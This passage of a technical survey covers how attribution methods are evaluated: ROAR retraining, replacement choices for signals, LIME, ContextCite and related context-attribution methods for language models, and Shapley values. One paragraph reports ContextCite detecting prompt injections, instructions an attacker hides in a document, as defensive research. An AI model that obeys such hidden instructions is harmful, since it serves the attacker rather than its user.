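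The replacement problem also affects the deletion test. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant because deletion aims to fool the classifier quickly, and blurring small regions doesn't do that. But an off-distribution picture also makes the output fall quickly. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who show that it is possible to search directly for the deletion order that lowers the output fastest. Such an order gets an excellent score without reflecting how the network treats ordinary pictures.

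### Retraining on damaged photographs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate lost evidence from unfamiliar pictures by training new networks on the damaged photographs. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every photograph in the training set and the test set.
2. In each photograph, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
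3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Do this five times.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of networks trained after the same share of pixels has gone at random.

The new network was trained on many images with grey patches, so it no longer makes errors just because the patches are unfamiliar. If its accuracy is low, the missing pixels probably carried information.

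ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the network's unfamiliarity with altered photographs, and only about 13 from missing information. This is strong evidence that a large fall in accuracy in a deletion test does not by itself show that the deleted pixels were important.

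Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were informative. Using the worst possible ranking, they removed the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the useful inputs.

On photographs, three slope-based methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal and often did worse. Two methods that combine slopes from many noisy copies of a photograph, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. The benchmark did not test grey squares, RISE or extremal perturbations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on a set of small pictures and found that extremal perturbations and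 Grad-CAM slightly beat the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap, so smoothness alone may raise the score. The 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If a map traces a teapot exactly, removing the pixels it marks leaves a teapot-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to label as a teapot. The map would then score worse than a less accurate one.

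The most serious objection is that the retrained network is a different network. Suppose the original recognises dogs only by their faces, and a map correctly highlights them. With the faces removed, a new network can learn to use tails and paws instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map fails the test. GANMEX's appendix therefore describes ROAR as more a measure of how well a method finds the key features in the dataset than a test of one particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems fair, but steady accuracy is still ambiguous, because it may mean that the pixels were useless or that others carried the same information.

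Cai and colleagues (2026) found another reason why ROAR rates respected methods below random removal. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it leaves in pixels with large negative attributions, which can be highly informative. A network typically turns class scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the only classes are "kite" (the bird) and "eagle", both with a score of 0, and a wing adds 1 to the kite's score and 2 to the eagle's. The probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to e / (e + e²) ≈ 0.27, even though its score rose. The wing therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite" and stays in the picture, where a retrained network can use it as evidence of a kite.

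Cai and colleagues' remedy keeps the highest-ranked pixels, removes the rest and retrains only the network's final layer, so most of the original network stays unchanged. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small datasets, their test ranked integrated gradients first, whereas ROAR had ranked that method below random removal. They count this agreement with theory as evidence for their test, which is partly circular, because a test of attribution methods shouldn't assume which method is best. But the test doesn't always confirm what they expected, since for one large image network it found integrated gradients almost indistinguishable from random.

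### Twenty-three ways to damage a signal

The same problem arises with signals such as heart recordings and engine noise, where stretches of time are covered instead of patches of pixels. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* replaces these stretches with either a constant or random noise, then measures how much worse several separately trained classifiers perform. Using several classifiers makes the result less dependent on any one network, but they may rely on different evidence from the network under study.

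In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They combined 23 replacements with 12 attribution methods, five types of network and five datasets. The replacements included zeros, averages, noise, smoothing, interpolation and copies of neighbouring stretches.

They removed stretches in both directions, once from the most important down and once from the least important up. If both orders make the output collapse, the replacement itself is wrecking the signal, which a deletion score alone would not reveal. Let Mᵢ be the class probability at step i when the most important stretches go first, and Lᵢ the probability when the least important go first. Over n steps, the separation is

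D = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³,

divided by its largest possible value. The cube gives most of the weight to the early steps. A second number, C, measures consistency, as the share of signals with a positive D minus the share with a negative D. The final index is the harmonic mean of the two sizes, 2|D||C| / (|D| + |C|), or 0 if the average D and C have opposite signs. A separation of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.8 give an index of 0.44.

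The best replacement varied with both the data and the network. On one set of fetal heart recordings, a ResNet had an index of 0.81 when the replacement was a copy of the stretch to the left, and 0.003 with the worst replacement. For a related network with nearly the same accuracy on the same recordings, zeros and the signal's average worked best. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned to rely on, so even a realistic replacement learned from the data may fail.

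The best default replacements were zeros, the signal's average and a simple filter that exaggerates sudden changes. Gaussian blur did about as badly as replacing values with numbers 100 times the signal's peak, probably because blur leaves the overall trend intact. But on a dataset for detecting rare faults, those extreme values were among the best.

The replacement can also change which attribution method ranks first. In a worked example with four methods, feature ablation ranked first and integrated gradients second when the replacement was random noise, but integrated gradients ranked first and feature ablation third when it was the signal's average. The best index was only 0.05 with noise, compared with 0.45 with the average. Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacements and weighting each ranking by the square of its best index, so the ranking from noise would count for about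 1% of the total.

Overall, feature ablation gave the most faithful results in their experiments. It removes one part of the signal at a time, much like the grey square. The test also removes stretches of the signal, so it may favour this method. Lengthening the stretches from 2.5% to 10% of the signal lowered the index for most replacements but hardly changed the ranking of the attribution methods. The main exception was Grad-CAM, which moved into first place among the methods for convolutional networks. Šimić and colleagues suspect that its blurry maps are better at capturing large regions.

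## Random deletions and a fitted linear model, from photographs to prompts

RISE scores each pixel by the average output over the random masks that keep it. An older method, LIME, also deletes random parts of the input, but then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the model's coefficients as the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to work with any photograph or text classifier that an examiner can run. Researchers now use nearly the same procedure on language models to find which passages in a prompt led to an answer.

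### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one prediction, it goes through these steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Keep a random number of the parts, chosen at random, and delete the rest. Deleted words disappear and deleted superpixels turn grey.
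3. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability of the class in question. Do this N times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their simulated experiments.
4. Give each sample z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The constant σ, called the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Choose K parts with lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly 0. Then find the coefficients of those K parts that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the classifier and g is the linear model.

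The linear model g is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network near this one input. If a superpixel's coefficient is 0.2, the surrogate predicts that putting the superpixel back raises the probability by 0.2, no matter which other superpixels are missing.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" with probability 0.24. The fretboard was among the superpixels with positive coefficients for "electric guitar", which makes the mistake understandable. In 2016, computing one such explanation took about ten minutes.

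The choice of parts limits what the coefficients can show. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no single superpixel is responsible, because the tone covers the whole image. The linear form also limits them, since a network can be strongly non-linear even close to the original input. An examiner can detect this non-linearity by measuring how well g reproduces f on the samples.

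### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice a fault. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

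The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged, by majority, whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

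| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from having a second look. But before the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also suggested other patterns, and afterwards they were much more certain. The fault was also easy for LIME to show, because snow fills whole superpixels. The experiment is good evidence that people can use this kind of explanation, but it gives little evidence of how often LIME would find a subtler fault.

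A second experiment used a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations contained words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on newly collected web pages (69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original). Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two versions were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one after another, but they did better with LIME's.

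### Different samples, different explanations

A common objection to LIME is that its explanations are unstable. Running it again with new random deletions, or with another kernel width, changes the coefficients even though the network and the input are the same.

If random deletions leave each part in half of N equally weighted samples, a part's coefficient is roughly the average output with that part minus the average without it. If deleting the other parts makes the output vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of this difference is about 2s/√N. Suppose s is 0.2 and two superpixels have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.03. With 100 samples, each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, and the two superpixels come out in the wrong order more than a third of the time. With 5,000 samples, this happens less than 1% of the time.

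Ribeiro and colleagues say the weights make their method "fairly robust to sampling noise." The weights keep distant samples, where the linear model may fit badly, from distorting the coefficients, but they also reduce the number of samples that influence the fit. If only 50 of 5,000 samples are close enough to the original to get a noticeable weight, the fit depends on about 50. Ribeiro and colleagues left for future work the question of how many samples are enough.

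More samples can't settle the choice of kernel width. The photograph of two dogs shows why. Let the output again be 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise, let D² be the number of dogs hidden, and run all four combinations. Weighted least squares then gives each dog a coefficient of

a / (1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²).

The coefficient is 0.44 for σ = 2, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. It approaches ½ as σ grows and 0, the leave-one-out effect, as σ shrinks. These figures have no sampling noise, so whether the dogs look important depends only on the width σ.

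Coefficients can reasonably differ between kernel widths because each width measures something different. A narrow kernel describes small deletions from the intact photograph, while a wide one averages over photographs with much of their content missing. But an examiner who reports a single list of coefficients has still chosen a width, and the reader can't see that choice. It is safer to repeat the procedure with fresh samples and several widths, and to rely only on the parts whose rank stays the same.

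### Which passages led to an answer

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. It often answers questions using documents that a user or a search system puts in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's idea to these documents to find which parts caused the model to produce a statement, rather than which parts support it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a wrong answer without supporting it.

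Their method divides the documents into d sources, usually sentences, and generates a response R to the question as normal. It then goes through these steps:

1. Draw a list v of d zeros and ones, each equally likely, and delete every sentence marked 0.
2. Compute f(v), the probability that the model would give the original response R after reading the shortened documents. The model doesn't write a new answer. The examiner multiplies the probabilities of the successive pieces of R.
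3. Convert the probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat for n lists, with n between 32 and 256, and fit the logits with lasso. The coefficients are the scores of the sentences.

All samples have equal weight, so there is no kernel width to choose. The drawback is that the scores describe prompts with about half their sentences missing. With a different kernel, the coefficients estimate Shapley values, as in KernelSHAP, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weights identified more influential sentences.

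Deleting text also avoids the grey patches of the image methods, since the sentences on either side of the gap are joined. But a deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie and then one beginning with "He", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

The 32 runs can be enough for a long document because most sentences have no effect on a given statement. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for nearly all of the effect. If only k of the d sentences matter and their effects add up, lasso is known to need a number of deletions proportional to k log d, which grows very slowly with the length of the document. The news articles in the tests averaged 32 sentences, so exact leave-one-out would have needed about as many runs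 as the smallest version of ContextCite. The Wikipedia articles in one question-answering set averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out would have needed about five times as many runs as that version.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted together. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across new random deletions, between the summed scores of the remaining sentences and the actual probability of the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists these two tests as the existing measures of faithfulness.

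On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, slopes, attention weights and similarity of meaning. Attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier word, came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 test, because leave-one-out finds the largest single drop by definition, so ContextCite can only do better when several sentences are deleted at once.

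ContextCite can also find prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. These make a useful check because the examiner knows which sentence should score highest. On Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the injection first in 90% of 20 hand-written attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 attacks. The main text of *ContextCite* gives "more than 95%" for both kinds of attack, which fits the pooled total but not the Phi-3-mini results.

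One of the failures was arguably a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article that contained an optimised attack, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarise the article without the attack.

### Three passages, two of them copies

Suppose someone asks a language model when a bridge opened and supplies three passages. Passages A and B both give the year, and C only mentions the period. Let the logit of the model's answer be 2 if A or B is present and −2 if both are missing, with 0.5 added whenever C is present. The best linear fit to all eight combinations, with no penalty, has an intercept of −1 and scores of 2 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C.

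| Passages kept | Actual logit | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A and C, or B and C | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C only | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Without C, both columns are 0.5 lower. (ContextCite's lasso penalty would reduce each score by 0.04.) The fit ranks the passages sensibly but is off by 1 in every row, because a linear model can't represent "A or B". It predicts that deleting A alone lowers the logit by 2, but the true change is 0.

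Leave-one-out has the opposite fault. It gives A and B exactly 0 and C 0.5, so the least useful passage comes out on top.

Leave-one-out does better in the top-1 removal test, but the fitted scores do better in the top-2 test and on the LDS, so an examiner who ran only the top-1 test would choose the wrong method. The top-1 test deletes A or B under the fitted scores, which leaves the log-probability unchanged, and C under leave-one-out, which lowers it by 0.05. The top-2 test deletes both A and B under the fitted scores, which lowers the log-probability by 1.62, and C and one copy under leave-one-out, which again lowers it by 0.05. Over all eight combinations, the LDS is 0.81 for the fitted scores and 0.57 for leave-one-out.

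Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few random deletions and checking the LDS on them before trusting the scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defends linear surrogates because they can reach a high LDS. But the example shows that a surrogate with an LDS as high as 0.81 can still be badly wrong about the effect of deleting any one passage.

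Copies are a practical problem because search systems often retrieve several pages that repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents that a model reads as page images. For each fact, it compares covering only the region that a benchmark lists as the source with covering every copy. If an answer remains correct when only the listed region is covered but fails when every copy is covered, it depends on the fact, and a single-region test would miss that dependence. Of the paper's 157 facts, which were selected rather than randomly sampled, 59 have copies, and 56 of those have copies on different pages. The paper also ran ContextCite and found its rankings only moderately stable between 64 and 128 deletions, so LIME's instability remains even without its kernel.

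*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) inserts duplicate passages and finds that methods based on each passage's marginal effect then fail. Its method, also called RISE but unrelated to the one for images, aims to suppress redundant passages, and the paper's test penalises methods that split credit between copies. Whether splitting is a mistake depends on the purpose, since shortening a prompt requires only one copy but tracing the source of an error requires finding both.

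### Adding interactions to the surrogate

The misfit in the bridge example disappears if the surrogate has one more term. With A, B and C equal to 1 when a passage is present, the formula

−2 + 4A + 4B − 4AB + 0.5C

reproduces all eight logits exactly. The coefficient of AB is the interaction, negative as in the loan example. The difficulty is that 100 passages have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to estimate separately.

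*SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few of these interactions matter. It writes the output as a Fourier sum, in which each term depends on one set of passages and changes sign each time the examiner deletes one of them. It deletes passages in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, rather than independently at random, so that it can find the sets with large coefficients without trying every set.

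*ProxySPEX* (2025) does the search with less computation. Given the same deletions, it predicted the effects of new ones better than lasso did. It also kept improving with more deletions, while lasso levelled off, as one would expect if the remaining error came from interactions. It matched SPEX's accuracy in about a third of the time for a small text classifier and a fifth for a model that links pictures and text.

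These gains require many runs. The tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n deletions for an input of n parts. For 100 passages, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32 to 256. For a long prompt, an examiner may have to choose between a surrogate that needs few runs but can't represent copies and one that can represent them but needs many more runs.

### Shortcuts to leave-one-out

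Other researchers keep leave-one-out as the target and try to compute it faster. Each of the d + 1 runs for a prompt with d passages processes the whole prompt again. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- A language model's internal values for a word depend only on the words before it. When the examiner deletes the tenth passage, the stored values for the first nine are still valid, and reusing them roughly halves the total work without changing the result.
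- Whole paragraphs can go first. The examiner then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs whose removal had a large effect.
- A smaller model from the same family can replace the large one. An 8-billion-parameter model costs about a ninth as much to run as a 70-billion-parameter one. The small model doesn't have to write the answer, only to score the large model's answer with and without each passage.
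- The small model can also do a first screening, which leaves the large model to score only the most promising passages.

On examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. Small models discarded half of all passages while keeping 90% of the important ones. Together, the shortcuts can be more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out.

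Apart from the reuse of stored values, these are approximations that worked on the tested data, and copies can make them inaccurate. If A and B are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph alone has an effect of 0. The search may discard one paragraph and keep the other, and the remaining copy would then get a high score that exact leave-one-out wouldn't give it.

All these methods also need the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't reveal. For models that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network on many of the model's prompts and responses. This network learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. They then use it to train a second network, which picks out the influential sentences of a prompt without running the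 language model. They describe the result as observational, not causal. It shows which sentences usually go with such a response, but the method doesn't check this by deleting sentences from the particular prompt.

### A bound on the number of calls

None of these shortcuts has a proven bound on how far its estimates can be from the true leave-one-out values. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove such a bound in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, under an assumption about the model.

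They give each passage i a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the passage and 1 deletes it. Values in between multiply the model's attention to the passage by 1 − wᵢ. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a fixed response. The target is φ(eᵢ), the value with only passage i deleted. This equals the result of removing the passage while the remaining words keep their original position numbers.

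A single backward pass gives the slopes of φ at w = 0, which provide a first estimate of every deletion's effect. But as with the saturated loan network, this estimate can be far off for a full deletion. The error comes from the higher-degree terms of the Taylor series, which expresses φ as a constant plus terms of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on in w. The degree-2 terms alone have n² coefficients for n passages, too many to compute for a long prompt.

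The algorithm samples these terms. It chooses a random direction in which all the wᵢ change together and computes how the slopes change along it, up to some degree N. Each computation gives a noisy estimate for every passage. The algorithm repeats this with several directions, drops the most extreme estimates for each passage, and averages the rest. For the passages with the noisiest estimates, it does an exact run instead.

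This works if the higher terms shrink quickly, a condition called stability. Write ‖Tᵣ‖ for the size of the degree-r terms, the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. The model is stable if, for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1,

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

and the result requires α(4) to be finite. Each further degree then has a bound at most a quarter as large as the one before. With high probability, every estimate is within ε · α(4) of the true value after

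O(min{n, √log(1/ε) / ε})

calls. For ε = 0.1 the second expression is about 15, and for ε = 0.01 about 215, each multiplied by a constant that the O leaves open. It does not depend on the length of the prompt. A direct adaptation of an earlier method, which Sam Gunn devised for tracing outputs to training data, needs a number of calls proportional to about log(n)/ε². Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of call can do better by more than a constant factor.

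Each call here takes much more computation than an ordinary run of the model, and the amount grows as ε shrinks. It computes first and higher derivatives through the whole model, which requires the weights, so a user who can only send prompts to a commercial system can't make such a call.

In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages. The seventh contained the answer, that a new ceramic coating turns blue when heated. This passage had the largest slope, so they computed its deletion exactly and estimated the other eleven. They ran 128 trials with 8 random directions each and used terms up to degree 4. The estimated size of the terms fell with each degree, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from the adapted earlier method.

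Liaw and colleagues call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that computing every deletion directly may be faster with twelve passages. They also measured the decline with the seventh passage always present, so their measurements give no evidence about stability for the passage that matters most. They tested four degrees in one model, which can't establish a condition that must hold for all degrees.

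The methods therefore offer quite different assurances:

| Method | What it estimates | Cost for d passages | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | Effect of deleting one passage from the full prompt | d + 1 runs | Exact |
| AttriBoT | The same | Up to 300 times less, or more | Exact if it only reuses stored values, otherwise none |
| Slopes | The same, from tiny changes | One forward and one backward pass | None for a full deletion |
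| Sketching | The same | About √log(1/ε) / ε derivative computations | Error at most ε · α(4), with high probability, if the model is stable |
| ContextCite | Average effect over random deletions | 32 to 256 runs | About k log d runs are enough if k passages matter and their effects add up |

ContextCite's assumption is easier to check, because one can test whether the linear fit predicts the effects of a few extra deletions. The sketching bound is proven, but it is less useful when strong interactions make α(4) large. In the bridge example, suppose that partly deleting A and B changes the logit by −4 · w_A · w_B. The degree-2 terms then have size 2.83, so α(4) is at least 16 × 2.83 ≈ 45. With ε = 0.01, the error bound is about 0.45, nearly as large as the effect of passage C.

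## A credit score divided among related variables

When two passages in a prompt contain the same fact, leave-one-out gives neither any credit. The Shapley value splits the credit between them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, and it is now one of the most popular ways to explain a score computed from a table of data, such as a credit score. The variables in such tables are usually related (older applicants, for instance, tend to have longer credit histories), and much of the dispute over Shapley values is about how to handle these relationships.

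### Credit averaged over every order

Let v(S) be the network's output when the examiner keeps only the variables in a set S and replaces the others. With d variables in all, the credit of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when i joins the variables before it. In the OR network, this gives income and guarantor 0.5 each, where leave-one-out gave both 0.

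The weights are easier to see with three variables. Suppose the bank also requires a clean repayment record, so it approves anyone who has the record and either an income or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, the record completes the approval in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first. Income and the guarantor each complete it in one order. The credits are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with leave-one-out effects of 1, 0 and 0.

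Shapley proved that only this rule has all of the following properties:

- The credits add up to the whole change in output, from no variables kept to all of them kept.
- Two variables that make the same difference to every set get the same credit (symmetry).
- A variable that never makes a difference gets 0 (dummy).
- If one score is the sum of two others, a variable's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two (additivity).

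Additivity is the least obvious of these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, other rules would also qualify, such as dividing the total equally among all the variables that make any difference.

### How SHAP estimates the credits

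Calculating the credits exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d sets, and each v(S) is usually an average over many runs with different replacement values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes two ways to estimate the credits for any model, as part of a framework called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The first is sampling, which they credit to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The examiner draws a random order of the variables, measures how the output changes when variable i is added to those before it, and averages the changes over many orders. In the OR network, income's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an estimate of its credit from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05.

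Their own method, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME in which a set that keeps k of the d variables gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four variables, a set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the output exactly with nothing kept and with everything kept. Lundberg and Lee prove that this weighting, with squared error and no penalty on the coefficients, makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

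In the OR network, the credits a and b must add up to 1. The two single-variable sets have equal weight and an output of 1, so the fit minimises (1 − a)² + (1 − b)², which gives a = b = 0.5. But this surrogate predicts an output of 0.5 when the income is removed, although the true output is 1. Shapley values divide a total fairly, but they don't predict the result of any particular edit.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two estimates on two decision trees, one with 10 variables and one that used only 3 of its 100. It found regression much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders for both trees.

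### An exact copy

Neither method specifies what should replace the variables outside S. In the loan example, replacements came either from all past applicants (marginal replacement) or only from those who matched the values in S (conditional replacement). Some papers call marginal replacement interventional or off-manifold, and conditional replacement observational or on-manifold.

The smallest example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. For instance, x₁ could be the income on the application form and x₂ the same figure from the tax office, both measured from the average so that their mean is 0. The network computes f = x₁ and does not use x₂. For the applicant in this example, both variables equal 1.

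| Variables kept | v with marginal replacement | v with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The choices differ only in the third row. When x₂ is kept at 1, marginal replacement still draws x₁ independently, so x₁ averages 0. Under conditional replacement, x₁ must also be 1. The marginal credits are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the conditional credits are 0.5 each.

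When two variables are imperfectly correlated, conditional credits move only part of the way toward an equal split. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point where all three variables are 1 and their means are 0. The marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3. If the variables follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, averaging over the orders in which variables can be added gives conditional credits of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the credits for x₂ and x₃ each approach 2.5.

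A variable can receive conditional credit without being an input to the model. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index, which the model does not use, among the variables to be credited, it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the other variables, and the credits of those variables shrank.

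### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, argue that the right choice depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. They support this with two experiments.

For the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. They ranked each applicant's variables by marginal or by conditional credit, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values and measured the change in the predicted log odds of default (the logit, which ContextCite also used). The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. They conclude that a refused applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model.

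However, this result follows from algebra. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the marginal credit of variable i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the variable's average. Setting the variable to its average removes exactly this amount from the log odds, so no ranking could do better on this test than ranking by marginal credit. The test also shows little about what applicants can do, since they cannot change their age to the average.

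For the second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest, sometimes including the one that matters. Ranking the genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, because conditional credit gave some credit to the dropped genes. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want the conditional ranking, since the model is only a means of finding the genes that matter.

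Elastic net, a linear method that spreads its coefficients over correlated variables, did about as well with ordinary marginal credits. It took seconds to fit, whereas calculating conditional credit took six hours on a laptop.

All of these models were linear, so they behaved the same way for impossible applicants as for real ones, but a neural network may behave differently.

### The causal case for marginal replacement

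Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the variables were independent and used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the right definition and that efforts to improve the approximation were a mistake.

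Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the network. In the real world, income may depend on education, and both on something nobody recorded. But the output has only one kind of direct cause, the entered numbers. If an examiner changes the entered income, the person's education doesn't change, so the entered education has no reason to change either. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, this is

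E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where Y is the output, "do" means that the examiner sets the values in S, and X_rest comes from its ordinary distribution. The redrawn variables keep their relations to each other and lose only their relations to the variables in S. The examiner needs no theory of how income and education affect each other.

Because x₂ is a copy of x₁, observing it reveals x₁, but changing it does nothing to the output, so Janzing and colleagues regard its credit of 0.5 as an error. The credit is consistent with Shapley's dummy rule, which applies to the game v rather than the network f. Under conditional replacement, x₂ raises v from 0 to 1 when it comes first, so it isn't a dummy in the game.

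Janzing and colleagues also report experiments in which marginal credits are more accurate. However, they used linear functions and took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the true answer, which is the marginal credit for a linear function, so these experiments support their conclusion much less than their causal argument does.

### Applicants who could not exist

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it asks the network about people who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch made this case against an older method, permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker of the ROAR test.) The examiner shuffles one column of the data, so that everyone gets somebody else's value, and measures how much the prediction error grows:

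importance of j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ],

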